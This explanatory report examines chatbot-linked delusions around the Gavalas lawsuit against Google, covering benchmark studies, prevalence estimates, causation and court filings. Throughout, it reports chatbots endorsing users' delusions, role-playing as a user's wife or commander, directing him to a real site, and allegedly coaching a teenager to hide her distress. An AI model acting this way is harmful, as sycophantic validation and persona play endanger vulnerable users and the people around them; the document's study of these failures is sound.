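Safeguards do not always weaken, however. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on a fictional user called Lee. One of the researchers had played Lee in a long conversation with ChatGPT, in which Lee came to believe that reality was a computer simulation. Each model was given either none of this conversation, the first 50 turns or all 116 turns, and then had to reply to a test message, such as Lee's plan to stop his psychiatric medication. Human raters scored each reply from 0 to 3 for risky behaviour, such as accepting the delusion, and for safe behaviour, such as challenging it or suggesting outside help.

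With the full conversation in context, Gemini 3 Pro's average risk score rose from 0.90 to 2.08, and GPT-4o's rose from 0.77 to 2.12. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 became safer. After 50 turns, GPT-5.2's safety score had risen from 1.71 to 2.71 and Claude Opus 4.5's from 1.96 to 2.79. These two models used Lee's earlier messages as evidence that he was unwell, whereas Gemini and GPT-4o adopted his view of the world.

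Differences between the tests may explain why GPT-5.2 improved with more context while the later GPT-5.4 got worse. Lee's conversation was short and increasingly bizarre, so even 50 turns gave a careful model plenty of warning. In the comparison by Moore and colleagues, the models already had up to 20 messages before the researchers added more. Some history may help a good model recognise a delusion, while hundreds of further messages may gradually make its replies less safe. Claude's safety score fell slightly to 2.47 with all 116 turns, but Nicholls and colleagues collected only one reply to each test message, so small differences like this could be chance.

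Their description of Gemini 3 Pro is the most relevant to the Gavalas case. It often tried to protect Lee without questioning the delusion, an approach they call "harm reduction within the frame". For example, it urged him to stay on his mood stabilisers, telling him that they protected his ability to record glitches in the simulation. When asked to help him explain the simulation to his family, it refused, but warned him that his relatives might try to medicate him and that this "would threaten us". When the researchers revealed that the conversation was a test, it said that it had reinforced his delusions.

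Gavalas was using an earlier version, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the published excerpts show something similar. Gemini's advice to withdraw from Doral was safe, but it gave that advice in the role of his commander within the story.

### Tests from 2025

One of the first tests for this problem appeared in September 2025, while Gavalas was talking to Gemini. *The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2025) uses 16 scripted conversations of 12 turns each, in which a user moves from loneliness or curiosity to a delusion and then to a dangerous plan. The user states the delusion and the plan openly in half of the conversations and only hints at them in the rest. Another model gave the replies two scores from 0 to 2, one for confirming the delusion and one for enabling harm. It also counted how often the chatbot suggested outside help, up to six times per conversation.

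Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 1.26 for confirming delusions and suggested help an average of 1.19 times. On the same two measures, GPT-5 averaged 0.42 and 3.75, and Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 0.26 and 4.56. The eight models as a group did significantly worse when the user only hinted. Gavalas's model was therefore among the weaker ones of its time on this test, although 12 scripted turns are a very rough imitation of how he used it.

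In Paech's *Spiral-Bench*, one model plays a highly suggestible user who responds to the chatbot as the conversation develops, and another labels the chatbot's protective and risky behaviour. The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking* reports scores of 87 for GPT-5 and 22.4 for DeepSeek-R1. Claude Sonnet 4 scored below ChatGPT-4o on Spiral-Bench, although it was the best of the eight models tested by Au Yeung and colleagues. Rankings depend on how a test represents the user and what it counts as harm, so a company can probably find a test on which its model ranks well.

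Google's statement on the lawsuit links to an evaluation of how chatbots handle self-harm. Angelo reports that Gemini 3 was the only model to pass all of the evaluation's critical tests. But Gemini 3 Pro came out in November 2025, the month after Gavalas died, so the result is not evidence about the model he used. It also doesn't show that Gemini 3 handles delusions well, because a model can recognise a plain statement about suicide and still agree with a user's delusion, such as that federal agents are parked outside. Nicholls and colleagues placed Gemini 3 Pro in their high-risk group.

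### Results for newer models

Moore and colleagues' comparison of later models is the most realistic because it uses real users' messages. The researchers gave each model a stretch of up to 20 messages and had it write the next reply. They then used GPT-5.1 to judge whether the reply showed a given behaviour. The table gives the percentage of replies that did.

| Model | Endorsed a delusion | Misrepresented its sentience | Expressed romantic interest | Discouraged self-harm |
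|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.8 | 56.3 | 58.2 | 25.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1 | 50.2 | 59.2 | 37.4 |
| GPT-4o | 36.7 | 45.4 | 50.0 | 30.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2 | 13.9 | 21.1 | 70.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3 | 27.3 | 31.1 | 47.4 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro endorsed delusions about half as often as the model Gavalas used, but it was just as likely to express romantic interest and almost as likely to misrepresent its sentience. These results suggest that a man like Gavalas would have found it harder in early 2026 to get Gemini to agree with his beliefs about federal agents, but not much harder to get it to act as his wife.

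These rates are much higher than in ordinary use because the researchers chose conversations in which the original chatbot had shown the behavior they were measuring. The judge was itself an OpenAI model, and its method agreed with human raters only about 78% of the time. Moore and colleagues also advise against comparing companies, because the models came out at different times. Still, the judge's errors can't easily explain a gap as large as the one between 32.1% and 1.2%.

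In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) tested a slightly later OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, but not Gemini. They simulated 16-turn conversations with distressed users, running each one with and without a delusion. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the delusion in fewer than 5% of their replies, compared with more than half for three smaller models whose weights anyone can download.

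When the researchers asked the weaker models to assess the user's distress, the models identified it about equally well whether or not the user was deluded, but acted on it much less when the user was. At the most dangerous stage, OLMo-3-7B suggested outside help in 37.2% of its replies to users without delusions and 8.3% of its replies to users with them. Telling a model to look out for distress may therefore do little for someone like Gavalas. Having the model check for a delusion and then plan its reply accordingly helped most, but some models were poor at spotting delusions.

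Newer models are not always safer. Moore and colleagues found that GPT-4o gave more delusional replies than its predecessor, GPT-4 Turbo, before such replies fell sharply with GPT-5.4. In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, the share of high-risk conversations rose in all four countries from GPT-3.5 through GPT-4o and GPT-5 to GPT-5.1. Some of that rise may have occurred because people trusted the later versions with harder questions.

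Tests can also miss how the public's version of a product behaves. Researchers usually reach a model through a programming interface, whereas the public uses an app with its own instructions and memory. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 56 conversations of 20 turns both ways and found large differences. In the ordinary chat window, ChatGPT-5 reinforced delusions less than ChatGPT-4o did. When they retested the programming interface two months later, the results were completely reversed, so even a careful test can go out of date without any announcement.

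None of these tests covers conversations lasting weeks. The scripted and simulated conversations have 12, 16 or 20 turns, and Lee's have up to 116. Moore and colleagues added up to 400 earlier messages in some of their experiments, but Gavalas and Gemini exchanged more than 1,000 on a single day. *DelusionEval* also leaves out chatbot memory, which Gavalas had for almost the whole period. All three companies have released newer models since, so the results apply to the chatbots of spring 2026 rather than those of December.

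### What the companies changed

Google announced changes to Gemini on 7 April 2026, about a month after Joel Gavalas sued. *An update on our mental health work* (Bell and Richardson, 2026) describes a "one-touch" panel that Gemini now shows when it recognises a possible suicidal crisis. The user can call, text or chat with a hotline from the panel, and the option stays visible for the rest of the conversation. Google also says it has trained Gemini not to agree with false beliefs and to "gently distinguish subjective experience from objective fact". The company promised $30 million over three years to crisis hotlines.

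The permanent panel is a sensible fix for fleeting reminders, because it stays visible whatever the persona says next. But it appears only if Gemini detects a risk of suicide or self-harm. In late September Gavalas was planning a raid on a storage centre, so the panel might not have appeared until his last days.

Bell and Richardson also describe protections for minors that stop Gemini from acting as a companion, claiming to be human or simulating intimacy. The same protections for adults would have ruled out much of what Xia said. The announcement does not mention human review or limits on repeatedly flagged accounts.

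Google gave no figures on whether the changes work. Guadalupe Hayes-Mota, a bioethicist at Santa Clara University, wants proof that developers use clinically validated guidelines, according to KQED's *Google Updates Suicide, Self-Harm Safeguards in Gemini as AI Lawsuits Mount*. The results for Gemini 3.1 Pro cannot show whether the changes work, because Google released that model in February and the tested version may not have had the new training.

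OpenAI made its main changes through new models. Nicholls and colleagues describe how GPT-5 put safety ahead of warmth when it replaced GPT-4o as the main model in ChatGPT, and how users complained that it was cold. OpenAI then tried to restore the warmth in GPT-5.1 and 5.2 while strengthening the safeguards, and reported better handling of mental health and emotional reliance. It retired GPT-4o in 2026. There is independent evidence that this worked, at least in tests, because GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 both did far better than GPT-4o. (An early version of GPT-5 had produced the chatbot's side of Lee's conversation, so the first attempt was not enough.)

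Anthropic began measuring how often its models encourage delusions and reported a marked improvement with Claude Opus 4.5. The model also did well in the study by Nicholls and colleagues, which supports this. But when Lee declared his love at the start of a conversation, Claude replied that it could not say with confidence whether it felt the same. Nicholls and colleagues suggest that this reply may come from Anthropic's guidance, which lets Claude express uncertainty about consciousness. Even if the uncertainty is honest, a lonely user could easily take it as encouragement. None of the three companies seems to have shown that its changes reduced the number of users who become delusional.

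### The case against cutting a user off

Psychiatrists have reasons to be wary of the simplest safeguard, which would be to refuse to continue or to close the account. Aquilina and colleagues summarise clinical advice to avoid both bluntly confronting a delusion and agreeing with it. A clinician acknowledges the fear, asks how the belief is affecting the person's life and guides them towards help. Direct contradiction can make patients defensive and damage the relationship that keeps them in treatment.

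A sudden cut-off might also have confirmed Gavalas's delusion, because he could have concluded that Google had silenced or killed Xia. The man who believed that OpenAI's executives had killed his Juliet reacted with threats and violence. Closing an account also removes the company's only way to show the user a hotline number, and the user can take the same story to another chatbot within minutes.

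Chatbots have milder options than ending the conversation. The safer models in the study by Nicholls and colleagues kept talking but stopped supporting the delusion. GPT-5.2 apologised to Lee for having gone along with metaphors that now felt real to him. When he asked for a letter telling his family about the simulation, it offered instead to help him write that his thoughts had been frightening and he needed support. Claude Opus 4.5, given the full conversation, was the warmest model in the study, and it still pressed him to call someone. A model can therefore refuse to share a delusion without being cold, though Nicholls and colleagues warn that a user might experience even a gentle change of tone as betrayal or gaslighting.

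Nobody has compared these approaches in real users, so we don't know which would have helped Gavalas. Ending the persona while keeping the conversation open seems the best first step, and that might have been enough in August, when he was still asking whether it was a game. By 29 September, he had reported driving to Doral with knives on Gemini's instructions. The risk to other people then outweighed the worry about upsetting him, and the case for urgent human review was much stronger, even if the review led to cutting him off.

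## How common are chatbot-linked delusions?

Nobody knows how common chatbot-linked delusions are. To calculate a rate for people like Gavalas, researchers would need to know how many chatbot users have no psychiatric history and how many of those users develop such a delusion in a year. Companies can count their users but mostly don't know who has a diagnosis, while hospital staff know their patients' diagnoses but often don't ask about chatbots. The published figures each cover part of the problem and measure very different things.

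### Why there is no official count

Epidemiologists often count cases of an illness by the standard diagnostic codes that doctors enter in patients' records, but chatbot-linked delusions have no code of their own. A patient who thinks Gemini is his wife might have the code for mania, schizophrenia or unspecified psychosis, none of which indicates that a chatbot was involved. The researchers in Aarhus and Nashville therefore had to search clinical notes for words such as "ChatGPT".

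*An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) discusses whether psychiatry should recognise chatbot-linked delusions as a separate condition. Agreed criteria would let researchers count cases in the same way, and regulators could log them as they log the side effects of medicines. But a new diagnosis would rest largely on anecdotes, and existing diagnoses may be enough, since a doctor can already note AI use as a trigger. Researchers could get much of the benefit by agreeing on criteria for studies without creating a new diagnosis.

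Even with criteria, borderline cases would be hard to count. Au Yeung and colleagues cite a 2026 YouGov poll in which roughly 10% to 20% of American adults believed that AI systems are already conscious. If that belief counted as a delusion, tens of millions of Americans would have one. *In Search Of AI Psychosis*, an essay on the psychiatrist's blog Astral Codex Ten, notes that psychiatrists don't call a thousand people psychotic when social media persuade them all of the same conspiracy theory, because the belief is shared, but each person might count as psychotic if chatbots persuaded them of a thousand different theories.

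Loose definitions also affect surveys of clinicians. JMIR Publications' *The Society of Digital Psychiatry AI Psychosis Survey Results* reports that a third of about 95 respondents said they had treated patients whose beliefs or symptoms had been influenced by AI. But the summary describes the same third as having met someone who used AI "for mental-health purposes", which could include people who only used it for breathing exercises as well as people with delusions.

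### OpenAI's estimate

The most widely quoted estimate comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimated that about 0.07% of users in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of a mental-health emergency related to psychosis or mania. OpenAI did not say how many people that was. According to Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis*, the usual figure of 560,000 is 0.07% of the 800 million weekly users that OpenAI's chief executive had recently announced.

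OpenAI warns that its estimates "may change materially" and that a system sensitive enough to find rare cases will also flag some people by mistake. The announcement gives no error rate, but if the system wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000, about 400,000 of the 560,000 people counted each week would be false alarms. The system could also miss people, since a man who calmly tells ChatGPT that he is married to it may not look like an emergency.

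The estimate does not show that ChatGPT made anyone ill. About one person in 300 worldwide has schizophrenia, so if people with the illness were as likely to use ChatGPT as everyone else, they would make up more than two and a half million of its 800 million users. Many of the people OpenAI detected may have been ill for years, and some may have been getting useful advice from ChatGPT.

### Anthropic's study of conversations

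In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a Claude model to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They found a severe potential to distort the user's grasp of reality in about 1,100 of them (0.076%), meaning that Claude had confirmed a delusional belief or supplied made-up information. Some of these users may therefore have received false information without being delusional.

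About 700 of the conversations (0.048%) showed signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief, for example by acting on it. Sharma and colleagues think the true figure is probably higher, because people who act on a false belief may never return to tell the chatbot.

Some of the conversations resemble Gavalas's. In one group, Claude used phrases such as "SMOKING GUN" and treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof that relatives or intelligence services were persecuting the user. Users often began with a suspicion and kept asking for confirmation. Distortion came more often from Claude agreeing with what users already believed than from Claude making things up.

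These percentages are shares of conversations, not people, so someone who opens fifty chats about a delusion could count fifty times, while someone who continues a single chat for a month counts once. The rate also depends on what people use the chatbot for. About 40% of the conversations were about software development, and fewer than 1% of those had a moderate or severe potential for any of the harms in the study, compared with about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. An app that people use mainly for companionship would probably have a higher overall rate than Claude.

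Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. This estimate assumes that the chatbot behaves like Claude and has similar users. Both assumptions may be wrong for Gemini, which endorsed delusions more often than Claude in the tests by Moore and colleagues.

### Surveys of users and their friends

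Surveys can produce much higher figures. Buck and Maheux also asked their 846 young AI users about experiences that might be delusional. About 13% agreed that AI communicates things to them that only they can understand, and about 6% agreed that others were using AI to harm them. But people can agree with a statement without firmly believing it, and some of the statements may be true. For example, about 13% agreed that AI interacts with them in a special way because of who they are, which is a fair description of a chatbot that remembers past conversations.

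Astral Codex Ten tried to estimate how many people become noticeably ill. In 2025, 4,156 readers answered a survey without knowing its subject in advance. They reported 77 cases of "AI psychosis" in themselves or among their relatives, co-workers and 100 closest friends. If each reader knew 150 such people, there were 77 cases among 623,400 people, or about one in 8,000. The essay rounds this to one in 10,000 a year, because chatbots had been popular for only about a year.

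As a check, readers also reported how many people in the same circle were identical twins or were called Michael, and the results came close to the known rates. This suggests that 150 was a reasonable guess. But the survey may still have missed cases, because people can know a friend's name without knowing that he thinks ChatGPT is alive.

Of the 60 cases that were clear enough to classify and seemed relevant, 19 involved an earlier psychotic illness and another 19 a major risk factor, such as drug use. In 16, the person had adopted odd ideas but remained mostly normal. In the other six, the person had become fully psychotic, and the reader who reported the case mentioned no earlier illness or risk factor. Counting only those six, Astral Codex Ten estimates a rate of about one in 100,000 people a year.

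This is the only figure here that is relevant to the Gavalas family's claim, and it depends on second-hand descriptions of six people. If two of them had a condition their friends didn't know about, the estimate would fall by a third. It is useful only as a rough guess at the scale.

Volunteered reports cannot be used to calculate a rate, because nobody knows how many users had the chance to report. They are also a poor guide to how many of those affected were previously well. In *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use*, 32.4% of 185 reports of harm mentioned earlier mental illness, and 5.9% mentioned earlier psychosis. By contrast, almost all the Vanderbilt patients whose psychosis had worsened had a psychiatric history, but neither group represents chatbot users in general.

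### Why similar percentages don't confirm each other

Several of the published figures look remarkably alike.

| Source | What it counted | Out of | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Users with possible signs of psychosis or mania | All weekly users | One week | 0.07% |
| Sharma and colleagues | Conversations with severe potential to distort reality | 1.5 million conversations | Eight days | 0.076% |
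| Aarhus University | Patients whom chatbot use may have harmed | Nearly 54,000 patients | Nearly three years | 0.07% |
| Bergson and colleagues | Patients whose psychosis worsened with chatbot use | 215,712 patients | Over three years | 0.013% |
| Astral Codex Ten | People with signs of "AI psychosis" | An assumed 623,400 people | About a year | 0.012% |

The match between OpenAI's figure and the Danish one is a coincidence. OpenAI counted users in a single week, whether or not ChatGPT had affected them. The Danish researchers counted psychiatric patients over almost three years, and included people with eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. If they had counted only the 11 patients with worsened delusions, their figure would be 0.02%, which doesn't match OpenAI's.

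Bergson and colleagues make this mistake themselves when they write that their estimate of 0.013% "converges with" OpenAI's evidence, which includes an estimate of 0.01% of messages. Their estimate is a share of patients over three years, so it cannot confirm a share of messages, and OpenAI's figure for users is five times as high as theirs.

### How many users would fall ill anyway?

People had first episodes of psychosis long before chatbots existed, and many who have one now will have been using a chatbot. *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17* (Jongsma, Turner and colleagues, 2019) combined studies of adults aged 18 to 64 and estimated 26.6 new cases per 100,000 people a year (margin of error 22.0 to 31.7). Most of the studies it reviewed were European, and rates varied widely between places. The rate was about 44% higher in men than in women.

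If 10 million people used a chatbot and it had no effect on anyone's mental health, roughly 2,700 of them would still have a first episode of psychosis each year, at a rate of about 27 cases per 100,000. About 260 would have one in any five-week period, which is slightly shorter than the period covered by the Journal's count of Gavalas's messages.

Many of these people would have no psychiatric history. In Parma, 58% of young first-episode patients had never seen a mental-health specialist. If the same proportion held for new cases among the 10 million users, about 150 people with no history would become psychotic every five weeks while using a chatbot that had done them no harm, and reporters could write many accurate stories about them.

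The number could easily be higher, because chatbot use is common at the ages when psychosis usually begins. Michigan Medicine's *AI and psychosis* cites research by the American institute RAND in which 22% of Americans aged 18 to 21 used generative AI for mental-health advice. People who are already becoming ill may also use chatbots more, which would raise the number further.

Therefore, if someone becomes ill after using a chatbot, even suddenly, the timing doesn't prove that the chatbot caused the illness. The same calculation doesn't prove that chatbots are harmless, either. If they caused 100 additional first episodes a year among these 10 million users, the total would rise from about 2,700 to 2,800, and none of the 2,800 families could tell from the timing whether theirs was one of the extra cases. A chat log can provide other evidence, such as whether the chatbot introduced a belief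 or encouraged the user to act on it.

### What would show an effect?

Nobody seems to have published a study of whether first episodes of psychosis have become more common since chatbots spread, and a small increase would be hard to detect. If Astral Codex Ten's strict estimate is right and none of the people it counts would otherwise have fallen ill, chatbots would raise the rate by one case per 100,000 people a year, or about 4%.

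The Central Denmark Region, with about 1.4 million people, would have roughly 370 first episodes a year at the international rate. A rise of 4% would add about 15, but chance commonly changes the yearly count by about 20 in either direction. A national register could detect a smaller change, but researchers would then have to rule out other explanations, such as stronger cannabis or quicker diagnosis. A very large rise, such as a doubling, should be much easier to detect.

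Researchers could also follow heavy chatbot users and people who rarely or never use chatbots, and compare how many in each group become psychotic. They would need to match the groups for age, drug use, family history and earlier symptoms. They would also have to measure chatbot use before the illness began, because people in the prodrome, the early phase before full psychosis, may turn to a chatbot when they start avoiding their friends.

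Randomly assigning people to use chatbots would avoid that problem, but the trial would have to be very large. Fang and colleagues' trial had 981 participants and lasted four weeks. At the ordinary rate, one would expect about 0.02 first episodes of psychosis among them in that time. Even if chatbots made first episodes ten times as common, the trial would probably have had none.

A dose-response pattern, in which more use goes with more illness, would be further evidence. Buck and Maheux's survey comes closest to testing this, although it measured symptoms that suggest a raised risk of psychosis rather than psychosis itself. People who had used generative AI scored almost the same as people who never had (13.9 versus 13.1). That is reassuring, but only 106 people had never used it, so the survey could have missed a moderate difference.

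People who used AI several times a day scored clearly higher, but those at higher risk were not significantly more likely to report sessions of more than 30 minutes. We would expect a difference if very long conversations were the main danger, though the longest category groups 40-minute chats with ten-hour ones. The frequent users may also have had symptoms before they began using AI so often.

Sharma and colleagues tracked changes over time in conversations rather than patients. Among conversations on which users had submitted feedback, the share with a moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, judgements or actions rose between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. New Claude models came out at about that time, but the people sending feedback may also have changed, and Sharma and colleagues say they do not know what caused the rise.

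Companies could run a better test with data they already have. In April 2025, OpenAI released an overly sycophantic update to GPT-4o and withdrew it within days, creating something close to an experiment. If signs of delusion in users' own messages rose after the update and fell after its withdrawal, that would be good evidence that sycophancy contributes to delusions. One clinician in the Society of Digital Psychiatry survey suggested that companies share conversations, with names removed, so that independent researchers could measure how common such harms are.

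### The same number of delusions, with different content?

Chatbots may change the content of delusions without making delusions more common. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* describes how reports of delusions about websites, satellites and messaging apps increased as those technologies spread. A rise in delusions about AI could follow the same pattern. Twenty-eight Vanderbilt patients had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use, which suggests that AI can become part of a person's delusion without them talking to a chatbot.

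This idea can be tested. If chatbots change only the content of delusions, the share of first-episode patients with delusions about AI should rise while the total number of first episodes stays about the same. If chatbots cause additional illness, the total should rise too. Chatbots might instead make people ill earlier than they would otherwise have been. The total would then rise and later fall back, and a study covering only the first few years could mistake this for a lasting increase.

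Even if the number of first episodes of psychosis never changed, the content of the delusions could still matter. A man who believes that his television is sending him messages has to work out for himself what they are telling him to do. Gemini gave Gavalas the address of a storage centre and told him when to go there. Each man would count as one first episode, although Gavalas and the people around him were in much more danger.

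## What would it take to show that Gemini caused his delusions and death?

When lawyers argue over whether a product made someone ill, they usually separate general causation, which is whether the product can cause the illness in anyone, from specific causation, which is whether it did so in a particular person. In an asbestos lawsuit, studies of thousands of workers have long settled general causation, so the trial is about one man's lungs and how much dust he breathed. Joel Gavalas's lawyers would have to argue both, because nobody has shown that a chatbot can cause delusions in someone who would otherwise have stayed well.

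Population figures can sometimes help with the specific question too. If researchers know how many times more common an illness is among people exposed to something (the relative risk), they can estimate the chance that the exposure caused any one case:

chance of causation = (relative risk − 1) ÷ relative risk

In a civil case, the family has to show only that causation is more likely than not. Statistics alone can show this only if the relative risk is above 2. In the earlier example of 10 million users, 2,700 people would have had a first episode of psychosis anyway, and chatbots caused 100 more. The relative risk is about 1.04, and the chance that a chatbot caused any one patient's illness is about 4%. With only statistics as evidence, all 100 families would lose, even though chatbots had harmed their relatives.

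But the formula treats all users alike, and a man who exchanges more than 1,000 messages in a day with a chatbot playing his wife may be at much higher risk than the average user. Joel also has a nearly word-for-word record of the exposure, which asbestos workers never had.

### The delusions and the death

A psychiatrist treating Gavalas would have wanted to know what illness he had and what was keeping it going, and could have named several causes without ranking them. A court has to decide whether Google did something wrong and whether that contributed enough to his death for Google to be liable. Under California's standard jury instructions, the wrongdoing must have been a "substantial factor" in the harm, meaning more than a remote or trivial one. It need not be the only cause, but it does not count if the same harm would have happened without it.

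The family could therefore win without proving that Gemini started the delusions. Even if Gavalas had been developing a psychotic illness since the spring, Gemini could still have been a substantial factor in his death if it turned him towards "transference" when he was frightened and deluded and might otherwise have reached a doctor. Conversely, Gemini might have started the delusions, but something else, such as the approaching court date, might have been the decisive cause of his death.

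The legal test is also harder to meet in one respect, because the family has to show that a defect or carelessness led to the death, not just that Gemini did. If Gavalas would have fallen in love with any competent chatbot and died as a result, a flaw in Gemini made no difference to whether he died.

### What the family claims

Joel is suing on behalf of his son's estate. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Google sued for Gemini's alleged role in wrongful death of Jonathan Gavalas* (2026) lists claims of defective design, failure to warn and negligence. The suit also includes claims of wrongful death and unfair competition.

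Law Commentary's *Google Sued Over Gemini AI Chatbot's Alleged Role in Man's Suicide* explains that a design defect makes a product unsafe even when the manufacturer builds it exactly as planned. In California, a design can be defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary user would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. According to TIME, the complaint attributes Gavalas's psychosis to engineering choices that made Gemini more engaging and lifelike, and states that "This was not a malfunction". Google's statement that AI models "are not perfect" suggests an occasional error instead.

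The failure-to-warn claim depends on how Gavalas would have responded to a warning. He found the voice creepy on the first night, so a clear warning that such conversations had drawn other users into delusions might have made him stop. By late September, a warning would probably have come too late. The negligence claim concerns Google's duty to take reasonable care, and ABA Journal reports an allegation that the company failed to build in alerts for psychosis and suicidal thoughts.

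California's unfair competition law covers unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices. To sue under it, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property, and Gavalas's $250-a-month subscription might count as such a loss.

Joel wants damages, including punitive damages, and a court order changing the product, according to a Guardian report carried by Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *USA* (2026). International Business Times UK lists four changes:

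- Gemini would shut down automatically when a system flags self-harm.
- It could not present itself as a user's "soulmate".
- It could not invent stories that involve real places and targets.
- Conversations at crisis level would go to a human reviewer.

Each request implies a different explanation of what went wrong. A ban on soulmate language would have mattered most in August, and a ban on invented missions would have mattered most in late September. Human review could have helped at any point after the flags began to accumulate, even if nobody ever learns how the delusions started. The automatic shutdown is the most doubtful of the four, since suddenly cutting him off might have seemed to confirm his delusion.

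### Google's defence

Google asked the court to dismiss the case in mid-May 2026. It argues that the complaint is framed around Gemini's design but really objects to what Gemini wrote, according to MLex's *Google moves to dismiss US case over Florida man's suicide* (2026). Google says such claims have consistently failed because product-liability law covers tangible things, and applying it to ideas raises "difficult" free-speech questions under the First Amendment. *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that Google also argues Joel has not alleged any basis for the unfair-competition claims. Google also says in its motion that Gemini referred Gavalas to a crisis line several times, including in one of their last exchanges (Beck).

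Gemini's referrals to a crisis line may help Google show that it took some care. They could also help the family, because Gemini presumably made them after detecting a crisis.

The argument about ideas has a well-known precedent in the federal circuit that includes California. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who had relied on a mushroom encyclopedia ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. The appeals court refused to treat the ideas in a book as a product. But it contrasted books with aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, and suggested that software that fails to do its job might also be a product. Gemini's declarations of love resemble the contents of a novel, while its fake lookup of a licence plate was more like a faulty chart.

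The family replied in June that Gemini's outputs "are not speech at all" and that a dangerous product gains no protection by imitating human language (MLex's *Google can't hide behind First Amendment in suicide case, US plaintiffs argue* (2026)). Google answered in July that nobody can sue over a "hazard" made up of words and ideas, or over editorial judgements about when Gemini should refuse to respond. It added that the First Amendment protects more than speakers (MLex's *Google files reply in support of dismissing US case* (2026)). Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* contains a similar argument, that restricting chatbots also affects users' freedom to receive information.

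A judge could separate the claims about Gemini's features from the claims about its words. A court can discuss automatic memory, the expressive voice and the lack of human review without judging any idea, but a ban on soulmate language regulates what Gemini may say. This distinction makes the family's case harder, because there is little evidence that voice or memory caused the harm, and the best evidence of Gemini's influence is in its words. Their strongest point may be that nobody reviewed the flags, since that claim concerns Google's conduct and a competent reviewer could plausibly have changed the outcome.

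The latest filing mentioned in press coverage is Google's July reply, and no outlet seems to have reported a ruling by early December 2026. A ruling on the motion would not settle causation, because at this stage a judge generally assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides only whether they could support a legal claim. Google could win on free-speech grounds even if Gemini did cause the death. If Joel defeats the motion, he would still have to prove that Gemini caused it.

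### Rulings and suits elsewhere

The closest precedent is Megan Garcia's suit against Character.AI and Google over the death of her son Sewell. In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of the claims proceed, including wrongful death (Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide*, 2025). She dismissed only the claim that the companies had intentionally inflicted emotional distress, finding that Garcia had not properly alleged outrageous conduct (Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*).

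Conway accepted that the app could be a product where the alleged defect was in the app itself rather than in the ideas it expressed. According to Brittain (2025), she also wrote that the companies had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM" are speech. The mother's lawyers, in Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), described the decision as being about foreseeable harms that the companies had a duty to prevent. Conway was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so her decision did not establish any of these things.

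*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free-speech group FIRE, calls the judge's First Amendment analysis "cursory" and argues that courts have rejected similar claims against other media for decades. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), for example, a California appeals court ruled against the parents of a young man who killed himself after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's records. But unlike Osbourne, who recorded the same songs for everyone and could not hear his listeners, Gemini wrote its replies for Gavalas, who was telling it that he was afraid.

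Conway's ruling does not bind a California court, and it concerned a 14-year-old. According to the law firm Wisner Baum, Google and Character.AI agreed in principle in January 2026 to settle five suits over Character.AI's chatbots, without publicly admitting liability. Garcia's suit was one of them, so a jury will probably never decide what caused Sewell's death.

Other courts are still working out how to treat chatbots. In July 2026 a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck pursue a defamation claim over false statements by Bard, Gemini's predecessor (Claims Journal (2026)). The ruling helps the family only a little, because defamation law has always dealt with words and causation is usually a simpler question in defamation cases. A widow suing OpenAI over a shooting at Florida State University is contesting the same free-speech defence, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech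 Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

A suit from November 2026 is closer to the Gavalas case because it also involves Gemini and a claim of no psychiatric history. The parents of a 13-year-old girl in North Carolina, whom the complaint calls Emma, allege that Gemini told her she had several severe disorders, helped her plan her suicide and coached her to hide her distress. EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026), which comes from her lawyers, describes her as a straight-A student with "no history of mental illness". Her father intervened in time. Many of the messages went through Google Search's AI Mode on a school laptop, and Google did not immediately respond to a request for comment (Love (2026), *Google AI in School Triggered Teen's Mental Health Crisis, Lawsuit Says*). The case has moved to a federal court in California (Law360, *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide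 Plot*).

The complaint dates both Emma's heavy use and the start of her crisis to December 2025. It will matter which came first, because depression often begins at her age and a girl who is becoming depressed may ask a chatbot what is wrong with her. Her case should still be easier to investigate than Gavalas's, because a psychiatrist can interview her and see how she does without Gemini. Her parents are also suing under California's companion chatbot law, which took effect in 2026, after Gavalas died.

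### Why his psychiatric history matters in court

A company is normally responsible only for harm of a kind that it could have foreseen. The family must show that psychological harm to users was a foreseeable risk, but not that Google could have foreseen Xia or the trips to Doral. Østergaard had described the danger in 2023, and news reports of chatbot-linked delusions were common by the time Gavalas opened Gemini. A psychiatric diagnosis would affect this question only if Google knew of it, so what he told Gemini and what its systems flagged matter more.

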